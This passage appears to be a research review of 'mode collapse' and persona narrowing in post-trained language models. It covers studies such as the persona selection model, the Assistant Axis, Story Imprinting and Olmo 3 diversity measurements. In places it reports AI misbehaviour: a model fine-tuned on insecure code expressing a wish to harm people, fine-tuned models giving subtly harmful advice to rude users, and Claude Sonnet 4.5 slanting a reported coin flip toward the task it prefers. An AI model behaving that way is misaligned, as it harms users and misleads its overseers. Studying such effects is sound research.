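In 2022 OpenAI offered developers both davinci, a base model from its GPT-3 family, and text-davinci-002, which it had trained to follow instructions. That November, a researcher published a long series of comparisons between the two, which popularized the term "mode collapse" for language models. The term came from work on image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture.

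When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. It often gave the next word of this reply a probability above 99%, and it used nearly the same template for "Are AIs real?". Davinci's replies varied much more. The example somewhat overstated the effect, though. When a reader entered only the question, about 36% of the replies began with "There is no simple answer", while about half confirmed that bugs are real.

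When the prompt asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The probability of text-davinci-002's top choice ranged from about 10% to 70% across differently worded prompts. It favoured the highest number even when the prompt described someone reporting the roll of a fair die.

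The researcher also looked for what they called attractors, endings that the model returned to after a disturbance. They changed a few words in the middle of a reply about bugs and let text-davinci-002 continue at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. The model worked the new words into the argument and then reached almost the same ending. When they inserted a whole sentence about how people naively mistake shadows for real things, the last sentence of the reply stayed exactly the same. One disturbance did lead to a different conclusion, that bugs are probably real, but the model was just as confident in the new continuation. The researcher found no comparable attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

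Simple rescaling of the probabilities does not explain these results. The most probable numbers under text-davinci-002 seemed unrelated to those under davinci, whereas rescaling would have preserved their ranking. Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the replies about bugs. At 1.9 the replies became incoherent, yet the stock phrases remained highly probable until a nonsense word interrupted them. If training had only sharpened the probabilities, some temperature would have restored replies that were both varied and coherent.

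The collapse also depended on the kind of text. When the prompt imitated a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 chose numbers more evenly than davinci did, but this worked much less well when the same code appeared inside a chat. This fits the idea that training had fixed the model on one speaker, because a conversation needs a speaker, while a Python interpreter prints the same kind of random number whoever is using it. The die result is harder to explain this way, because an honest speaker reporting rolls of a fair die should still give every number equally often. Perhaps the assistant itself had become repetitive, as well as replacing other speakers.

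### The correction and the reply

The researcher originally attributed the narrower output to RLHF, and named RLHF in the title, but soon learned that OpenAI had not used it for text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI had used SFT on responses written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Those outputs came from a mixture of earlier models, with few if any from base models. If some of the earlier models had been trained with RLHF, SFT on their outputs could have reproduced its effects, so RLHF may still have played an indirect role.

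Davinci was also the wrong baseline, because OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 on another base model, code-davinci-002. The researcher reported that code-davinci-002's random numbers were usually very similar to davinci's and just as unrelated to text-davinci-002's, so the argument from the order of preferences still holds. The observed behaviour is also still valid, but its cause was SFT on selected responses. As the SFT loss implies, this training can remove a model's variety without any reward.

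In early 2023, other researchers compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They measured the entropy of the token where the model had to give its number. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so they also calculated an upper bound on the entropy by assuming the remaining probability was spread evenly. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. Across two of the original prompts and two new ones, which imitated a Python session and a command line, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the trained models.

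They also used the base model davinci to repeat a test in which text-davinci-002 had kept ending a story early by having its narrator, a lawyer hired by an AI system, walk out. The lawyer left in six of davinci's ten continuations, and three of the others became repetitive. However, they had set the temperature to 0.3, which narrows any model's output. The result shows that the ending was already likely under a base model, so it is a poor example of a habit created by post-training.

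According to the reply, the KL penalty in RLHF should keep entropy close to that of the starting model, while ordinary SFT has no such protection. This protection depends on the penalty's strength, since under a weak penalty a small difference in reward can make one output nearly certain.

The main objection was that measuring the entropy of one token can fail to reveal the collapse of a whole text. OpenAI researchers had once over-optimized a GPT model for a positive-sentiment reward, and whatever story they gave it, the continuation ended up describing a wedding party. Such a model might have many options for each word and still always write about a wedding. The critic who raised this objection also found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than text-davinci-002's, and suggested comparing the meanings of complete outputs. A co-writer of the reply had already tried this, but the software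 had assigned large distances to similar texts.

The researchers later added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did show lower entropy after RLHF. Their own tests therefore support only the conclusion that RLHF did not narrow this set of one-token answers more than SFT did. They provide little evidence about which personas either method removed, because a random number reveals hardly anything about its speaker.

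### Where the loss occurs during training

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) addressed the dispute by measuring the diversity of a model's next-token predictions separately from the diversity of its complete outputs, and tracking both through a controlled training pipeline. SFT and the reward-based stage affected the two kinds of diversity differently, so measuring only one may lead researchers to attribute a loss of diversity to the wrong stage.

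In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next steps, and found that it often falls as a response gets longer. Alignment training reduces it further. A model might therefore have many ways to begin an answer but few ways to finish it. Because the branching factor doesn't show which persona a branch belongs to, a drop could mean either that the model lost a persona or that a persona became more predictable.

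Earlier studies had variously blamed DPO for the loss in storytelling, the reward stage for the loss in creative tasks and SFT for the loss in reasoning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suspected that these disagreements might come from differences in training data. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. All the versions have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, but they belong to three lines:

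- Think learns from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, followed by DPO and RL.
- Instruct goes through the same three stages with a broader collection of SFT data from more sources.
- RL-Zero applies RL directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues gave each version the same prompts from 15 tasks, including mathematics, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written reasoning. They then measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

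| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct lost less than Think during SFT but considerably more during DPO. This makes it hard to argue that one method causes collapse in every model. However, the two lines are not fully independent, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the net result of a steep fall and a partial recovery on broader data.

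RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's diversity, even though it uses no KL penalty. One likely reason is that a reward for correctness scores all correct answers equally, so it doesn't favor one over another. RL-Zero also changed much less in areas that its rewards did not cover. Judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for Think and Instruct. RL-Zero shows that RL doesn't always remove diversity, but it doesn't show that a model can become a good general assistant without losing it.

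Two other papers support the emphasis on SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that SFT raises the chance that a model's first attempt at a problem succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts does. It also reports that later RL does not restore the lost diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes the loss to fine-tuning data that is much less varied than the pretraining text, and finds that the problem is worse in larger models.

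The meanings of the Olmo models' answers converged even when their wording did not. In the story task, the trained Think model's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Sharpening every token's probabilities should normally reduce both, so sharpening is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still have contributed, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, where base models may repeat phrases and so score unusually low for varied wording.

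Some of the loss of diversity has nothing to do with personas, because a model that stops making mistakes also stops producing a variety of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated this effect by remeasuring diversity among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Even the remaining loss could come from a single competent writer settling on one way to solve each problem.

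The questions about values come closest to testing for lost perspectives. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity. But according to a classifier that detects contradictions between texts, Think's answers still tended to contradict each other, while Instruct's no longer did. Think might still have expressed several points of view in similar language, or it might just have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which, and they point out that a narrower distribution does not show which perspectives are missing.

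They also switched off Think's written reasoning to see whether the format had caused the collapse. Its answers became less accurate but no more varied, and they conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot solve the problem. The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, since removing the reasoning is only one such change. Verbalized sampling, another inference-time change, recovers some variety without retraining.

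### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests language models on tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. It compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each: Meta's own assistant, and three models trained with Tulu 3, an openly published recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full process.

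In the simplest task, each model generated 1,500 integers from 0 to 10. The post-trained models deviated from an even distribution roughly ten times as much as the base models did, and they strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference.

A uniform rescaling of token probabilities does not explain why post-trained models choose integers less evenly than base models. West and Potts raised the temperature of each 8-billion-parameter post-trained model until its next token had at least as much entropy as the base model's. The post-trained model's choices were still less even, because much of the added probability went to text that was not a valid answer. Matching two models' entropy therefore does not necessarily match the variety of their useful answers.

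When asked for ten numbers in a row, the post-trained models used the whole range much more evenly than when asked for one. At the larger size, the three Tulu models came closer to an equal share for each number than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repetition. Ten random choices from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base models most often produced three, while the post-trained models most often produced none. The post-trained models could therefore still produce the numbers they left out when asked for only one.

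People trying to be random often favour 7 and avoid repeats. The numbers fit two explanations. Post-training may have made a human-like speaker more probable than a source of genuinely random numbers, or it may have strengthened these habits in a human-like speaker that was already dominant.

The games show how much predictability can hurt a model's performance. West and Potts had each model play ten-round games of rock paper scissors against an opponent that could see the probabilities of its next move. They also had each model choose where to hide from a seeker with the same advantage. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter models and give the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

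| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT caused most of the narrowing in hide and seek, but DPO added substantially to it. In rock paper scissors, every post-trained model was also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models were not. Post-training evidently changed how the models responded to the history of the game as well as how concentrated their choices were.

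In the last task, people judged four-line poems by three of the larger models. In all four contests, they ranked the base model's poem most original and an assistant's poem most pleasant, and they tended to prefer the pleasant poems. This fits the idea that training on preferences favours a pleasant writer, but the sample was small, with only five poems from each model on each topic. The assistants also received their chat templates while the base model received bare text, so some of the difference in these tasks may come from the template.

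### Similarity between different companies' models

A lost persona should be easier to recognize if models from many companies converge on the same style and ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models often gave similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver. If each company's training had narrowed its model in an arbitrary direction, the models would have repeated themselves but differed from one another.

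Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute that description in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They obtained responses to the same request from 43 of the models in the original project and had another language model label what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of the responses, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. In new responses from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the river appeared in 80.5%. They therefore find one dominant idea and many rare ones, so the responses are still highly concentrated. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

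Schaeffer and colleagues' more general criticism is that Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated prompts as their baseline. Jiang and colleagues treated two responses as highly similar if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, whereas responses to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.1. But responses to the same prompt share a subject, length and register even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses with different ideas about the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase diversity. That is still about two to three times the rate for responses with different ideas, so the similarity is real but considerably smaller than it appeared in the original comparison.

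Another of the original measurements counts how many models produced the 50 most similar responses among all 1,250 answers to a prompt. The average was about eight. The count would be one if no two models' answers ever overlapped, and about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. Eight therefore indicates some convergence, but nobody has measured the equivalent count for 25 different writers answering the same request.

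There is no matched set of human answers either. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a model that does so most of the time may be reproducing people's preferences. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers in a small pilot meant to sample humans, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Even if studies confirmed that language models share metaphors more than human writers do, that would not show that post-training is the cause, because different companies' models may have learned the same metaphors from similar pretraining text. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* provides more direct evidence, since the same models' metaphors for time became more varied without the chat template.

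Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied responses by rewording the prompt. Telling 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the number of dimensions that the pooled responses effectively occupied in the embedding space, from 44 to 120. Among responses whose idea the labelling model could identify, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective rewordings. It is unclear whether the rewordings also produced new ideas, because the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the labelling model could no longer classify many of the responses. These results are compatible with a prior that strongly favours one kind of writer, and also with a single writer who has a favourite metaphor and changes it on request.

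## Whether the default is a single assistant character

A model that gives similar answers in every conversation may have learned to play a single assistant character. It may instead play one of several similar assistants, some warmer or blunter than others, with the choice varying between conversations. Or training may have shifted everything the model writes towards the assistant's habits, so that the novelists and villains it plays also sound a little like assistants. In the mixture formula, the first two explanations change p(persona | context), while the third changes p(text | persona, context) for every persona.

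Sampling one reply per conversation can't show whether a model's default is a single character or a mix of several. Suppose a model that gives advice on risky decisions recommends the bold option half the time. It could be one character who picks at random, or an even mix of a daring character who recommends the bold option 90% of the time and a cautious one who does so 10% of the time. Asking a second question in the same conversation would help distinguish them. If there is a single character, the chance of a bold second answer is still 50% after a bold first answer. If there is a mix, a bold first answer raises the probability of the daring character to 90%, so the second answer is bold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This test still needs a control, because a model's second answer may match its first only through a tendency toward consistency. Most of the available evidence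 is less direct than this test.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic set out the persona selection model, according to which pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. The language model draws on these for hypotheses about the Assistant, the character who speaks in the assistant's turn of a dialogue. The Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs a prompt with a response and serves as evidence about the Assistant. Training on it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have responded that way, and less to the others.

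In this theory, post-training produces a posterior over possible Assistants, which serves as the prior at the start of every conversation. The researchers explicitly deny that this distribution contains only one coherent character who stays the same in every context. Chance and the conversation can still change which version of the Assistant replies. The theory therefore predicts a range of related characters, but not how much they differ.

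The theory's best support comes from cases where narrow training has broad effects. When researchers fine-tuned a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, it also began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. According to the theory, this happens because the training makes the model act like the sort of person who would slip security flaws into someone's code, and such a person may well be malicious. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same responses no longer have this broad effect. A malicious assistant is far more likely than a helpful one to insert flaws that nobody asked for, but both would insert them on request, so the likelihood ratio for requested flaws is close to 1 and they are hardly evidence of malice.

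The researchers are unsure how complete the theory is and whether it will hold as developers do more post-training. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities, and they think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only conditions the base model's predictions. They also consider whether some goals might not belong to any character. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, even if none of the characters wanted to hold the user's attention.

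They also don't claim that a model always stays in character. When a user sent only "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with lines of Python, as if the message were part of a program. They attribute other strange behaviour, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any behaviour that doesn't fit a character could count as a poor portrayal of one.

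### The Assistant as a direction in the activations

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant character inside three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to generate 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and to write five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then filtered out answers that did not express the role well enough.

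For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers. This gave the role one vector, or two if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes played it while still calling itself an AI. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles.

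The most important direction was almost the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. To locate the default, Lu and colleagues collected answers to the same questions with no system prompt, or with one that told the model to respond as itself. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from the consultant end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default minus the average for the fully played roles, and this closely matched the most important direction.

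The default is therefore unusual in one respect and near the middle in the others. But its position is an average over 1,200 answers, and a varied family of assistants could have the same average as a single character. The spread of the answers would be better evidence of which it is. The companies' defaults also differ somewhat. Of the traits listed, Gemma's was closest to calm and methodical, and Llama's to strategic, patient and diplomatic.

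Lu and colleagues also asked whether the axis exists before post-training. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B role-played answers written by the post-trained version, and found nearly the same main directions in both models' activations. The base model therefore already distinguishes these characters when it processes their answers.

Next they took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. Base models do not reliably answer questions, so they prompted the models with the start of a self-description, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. A language model sorted the completions into categories.

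Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. Speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other changes differed between the models. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's less often called themselves creative or curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds traits such as being an AI.

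The experiment shows which characters the direction produces in a base model, but not how probable those characters are without steering. Adding the vector pushes the model towards consultants whether they would otherwise appear in a tenth of its completions or a thousandth. Estimating how far training changed the prior would require giving the base and post-trained models the same openings without steering and comparing how often each kind of speaker appears. An inherited character is also compatible with all three accounts of the default, because training could have selected one consultant, kept a family of consultants, or made every character more like a consultant.

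Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that a model can keep its default identity while playing a role. They gave the post-trained models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" The models usually accepted the role but still introduced themselves as language models. Steering them away from the Assistant made them more likely to abandon that identity. Qwen, for example, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. When steered most strongly, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose whatever the role.

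### Narrators who stay the same

Researchers can also look for a persistent writer in the stories that models generate. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) uses the literary idea of the implied author, the personality that a reader infers from a text, as opposed to the person who wrote it. The study compared three OpenAI models: davinci-instruct-beta, which was trained to follow instructions; text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF; and gpt-3.5-turbo, which was further tuned for conversation.

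Hamilton's prompts varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, the intended reader, and the type of story. Each of the six features had three settings, and the request was phrased in two ways. Three models each wrote one story for every combination, for a total of 4,374. Software then grouped the stories by shared vocabulary.

The software found no coherent topic in most of the stories from the two older models. The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo fell into far more recognizable groups, some as specific as a village, a tree and a man called Kofi. Characters named Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred even when the requested author changed. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to write as different authors, and suspected that too much alignment training was the cause.

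This was an early warning, but it did not measure the effect of post-training, because all three models had already learned to follow instructions and there was no base model to compare them with. The newest model may also have written more coherent stories, which would make their topics easier to detect. Vocabulary is only a rough guide to an author, since a writer can imitate many voices and still favor the name Amara in all of them.

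Language models may also repeat a story because of their training data rather than because one character dominates. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces one such story, about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, to training data. If the repetition comes from particular documents, several personas could share the habit of telling that story.

### One approach to every problem

Advice is a better test of character than a name in a story, because the same facts can call for comfort from one adviser and a rebuke from another. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared models with popular human replies to 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit. They use "persona" for the approach of a single reply, not for a character that persists across replies, so one person could use all of their five categories:

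- A Healer comforts people and supports their ability to decide for themselves.
- A Stoic challenges them constructively.
- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler comforts them in a way that bypasses their judgement or accepts unsupported claims.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

A judge model classified 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, compared with between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies from each of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kumar and colleagues also calculated an effective number of approaches, which is 1 if every reply takes the same approach and 5 if all five approaches are equally common. It was 3.87 for the human replies and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

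However, the human replies came from different people, each of whom may also have adapted to the situation, so a single human adviser might score much closer to the models. The comparison is fairer for responsiveness. The human replies varied systematically between the 14 contexts, while in each one every model gave fewer non-Healer replies than people did.

In the Olmo 3 models, most of the increase in Healer replies appeared at the SFT stage. On a larger set of 1,652 situations, the base model took the Healer approach in 26.9% of its replies, compared with 70.2% for the SFT version, 78.2% for the DPO version, and 74.0% for the final Instruct model. Kumar and colleagues caution that comparing released models does not isolate the effect of one training method. All three judge models they tried detected the rise in Healer replies, but only one detected a fall in the variety of approaches.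 The base model matched the human replies' approaches little better than chance would, so it was not better at choosing an approach to suit the situation.

The final model could still use the other approaches. Kumar and colleagues sampled six replies to each situation where the human had replied with a challenge, and at least one of the six was a constructive challenge 7.9% of the time. The figure rose to over 20% on a smaller, matched set of situations when they gave the model guidance derived from the human reply.

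They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict from the prompt whether a situation called for support, challenge or practical help. The probe's accuracy, averaged equally over the three categories, was 65.4%, while the model's replies took the correct approach only 30.8% of the time. For situations that called for challenge, the figures were 75% and 5%. The activations contained information that the replies did not reflect. But a probe that saw only the input embeddings, the model's initial representation of the words, reached 59.9%, so much of that information may come from the wording of the post rather than from any judgement about what the person needs.

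A narrow range of approaches need not mean a narrow range of characters. After Kumar and colleagues trained the model on selected replies of its own and then rewarded good advice, the accuracy of its replies rose from 30.8% to 44.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed about the same. The improvement could come from a single assistant character that had learned to be firm when appropriate. Training directly on the human replies brought the variety of approaches back to the human level. But more than half of the new model's replies were Doomer in cases where the human had offered a constructive challenge. This model had recovered a wider range of writers, including some who give bad advice.

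### Traits that spread between similar characters

Fine-tuning on stories about humans can change how a model behaves as the Assistant, which would be unexpected if the Assistant were a separate character with its own identity. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this with synthetic stories in which all the characters are human. In one experiment, a helpful character gives good advice until someone insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 6,000 stories, 100 of which contained this behaviour. Afterwards, in ordinary chats, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

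Preferences that no character stated also transferred. In another set of stories, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narration described body language that suggested pleasure or dislike. The model Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories that suggested pleasure, 16% after stories that suggested dislike and 43% after neutral ones.

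A third experiment tested which characters have the most influence. Half of the stories featured a helpful character and the other half a dismissive one. When told not to do something, one had the odd habit of talking about bees and the other of talking about crows. The researchers trained a second model with the habits swapped, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it showed the dismissive character's habit more often, so it had learned both habits and associated each with a kind of character.

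The paper calls this the affinity effect and uses it to test which people the Assistant resembles. In one version, the characters differed only in the university named on objects such as their cups and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of characters from elite universities at a rate of 49.6%, versus 21.7% for the others. Developers do not train assistants to have attended elite universities, so the Assistant's resemblance to these characters is probably a by-product of other traits.

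According to *Story Imprinting*, these results complicate the persona selection model. A story about two people is not direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, and pretraining is unlikely to have produced a character who brings up bees when told "don't". In terms of the mixture formula, the stories changed what helpful characters write after a particular trigger, and the Assistant changed with them, but the probability of each persona may not have changed. Post-training may likewise change characters as well as select among them.

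This favours a family of characters over a single isolated one, but it also makes the size of the family hard to define. If habits pass easily between neighbouring characters, the boundary between two similar assistants may be largely a matter of convention. One limit of the evidence is that the helpful and dismissive characters may have differed in ways the researchers did not intend. The effect largely recurred in a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, so it does not depend on an Assistant created by post-training. But it became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data.

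### Inside and outside the chat template

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models in the middle of a dialogue. It supports the claim that the prior is narrow once the chat template indicates an assistant. A stronger claim is that training has made the assistant the most probable writer of any text, including a recipe, a court judgment or an angry letter. The first claim could be true without the second, because post-training teaches the model to treat the template itself as evidence that the assistant is writing.

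Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. In the first, the assistant has a prior probability of 1% in plain text, and the template is 10,000 times as probable when the assistant is about to speak as when anyone else is. In the second, the prior is 50% and the template is 100 times as probable. Inside the template, both models give the assistant a probability of about 99%, so no test in a chat window can distinguish them. Without the template, the first model would write as the assistant in 1% of documents and the second in 50%.

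| | Assistant's share in plain text | Strength of the template | Assistant's share in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template-bound prior | 1% | 10,000 | 99% |
| General prior | 50% | 100 | 99% |

Post-trained models without the template behave more like the first model. Yun and colleagues' bare instructions and the metaphors about time both produced more varied output. "The Persona Selection Model" goes further and reports that, outside dialogues, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. Given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 did not write the poem that would be expected from a model that defaulted to an assistant in every context. It apparently treated the words as an entry in the metadata of a programming notebook and continued from there.

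The researchers also report exceptions. In one test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks to give it. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a request for help with a mass poisoning. The researchers had the model continue the user's turn from the point where the user announces the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, it generally favoured the result that led to the task Claude prefers. Its base model typically gave both results about equal probability.

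A larger prior for the assistant doesn't explain the coin flips well. Even if the model had mistaken the user for an assistant, an honest assistant would report heads and tails equally often. It seems more likely that training has changed what the model predicts for other speakers and for events in the world. The researchers suggest that the model might give the Assistant's traits to other characters, or might have learned to expect situations to turn out as the Assistant would like.

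The coin test contains a dialogue, so it does not show how far the slant extends. In a second example, which has no dialogue, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, and it always changed the subject. They report no matching result for the base model, and developers train especially hard against this kind of content, so the example is weak evidence about the implied writers of ordinary prose.

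## How much evidence it takes to change the persona

Lowering a persona's prior and making each example count for less can lead to the same crossing point, so telling the two apart requires measuring the whole curve, from no examples to many.

### A law for the whole curve

Arora and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next example after it has seen n examples of the same kind. With two candidate personas, the formula is

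p(next example) = [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)]

ρ₊ is the prior of the persona that the examples come from, and ρ₋ is the prior of its rival. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the persona and the rival would each produce one such example. K is the evidence weight. The expression averages P₊ and P₋, weighting each by the posterior of its persona after n examples.

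In the earlier worked example, the persona had a prior of 5% and gave a particular answer 80% of the time, while the assistant gave it 40% of the time. At K = 1, the formula gives that answer a probability of 42% with no examples, 65% after five and almost 80% after eleven. The probability can never exceed 80%, the persona's own rate. The level at which a measured curve flattens therefore gives an estimate of P₊, but the prior and K both have to be estimated from the curve's shape.

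The derivation treats all the examples as identical, so the law describes an average curve, not the response to a particular prompt. It also has to be simplified when there are more than two candidates, since each could assign a different probability to the examples of every other. Arora and colleagues made many of these unobserved probabilities equal, which leaves 16 parameters for five candidates instead of 31. When they let all the probabilities vary, the law fitted the data slightly better but extrapolated much worse.

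### Small models with a known prior

To check the fitted prior against a known one, Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on artificial text from five hidden Markov models, each used equally often. The transformers had 1 to 16 layers and about 8 million to 114 million parameters. Each hidden Markov model stands in for a persona because it is a consistent source of text that the transformer has to identify from context.

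Each prompt strung together short sequences from one source, and the outcome measured was the probability that the transformer gave to the correct last token of each sequence. Transformers with one or two layers did not learn from the context. For the others, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matches the training data and is good evidence that they really are priors.

The law's advantage is less certain when predicting the rest of a curve from its start. When Arora and colleagues fitted it to the first 5% of each curve, its typical error on the rest was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve. When they used the first 10%, the power law did slightly better on average.

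They then simulated post-training by fine-tuning each transformer on text from only one of the five sources. Beyond a certain amount of this SFT, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, and larger models needed more SFT to shift. The probabilities P₊ for the other four sources also fell, so the transformer predicted their text less accurately even when the context made the source clear. This decline began after about the same amount of SFT in models of every size. Arora and colleagues conclude that a small amount of post-training mainly changes the prior, while a larger amount also changes what the model has learned about each source.

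Comparisons of model size can mislead if the small models are undertrained. In another version of the experiment, every transformer trained for the same number of steps, which left the small ones undertrained. Their P₊ values collapsed much sooner than those of the large ones, which made the large models seem more resistant to SFT than they were. Comparisons between small and large commercial models could have the same problem.

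DPO did more damage. Arora and colleagues used text from the favoured source as the preferred response and text from the other four as the rejected response. Training lowered P₊ for all five sources, including the favoured one, which the DPO loss permits. The undertrained small models completely lost their ability to predict the favoured source.

Every curve also fitted the data worse as DPO continued, and the detailed results show the same for SFT. For the 8-layer transformer, the Bayesian law's error rose from 2.8% at the smallest amount of SFT listed to 11.2% at the largest. The three non-Bayesian curves got worse by almost exactly as much, so the poorer fit is not evidence that training replaced Bayesian updating with a rule that one of them describes. But it does make the fitted prior and K least reliable for the models that training changed most.

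### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

The same study includes one of the few direct comparisons between a base model and its post-trained counterpart, Llama 3.1 8B Base and Instruct. The study's three personality evaluations cover Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement, with "Yes" or "No" as the answer. Someone with the trait would accept some statements and reject others, so a model cannot match the persona by always answering "Yes".

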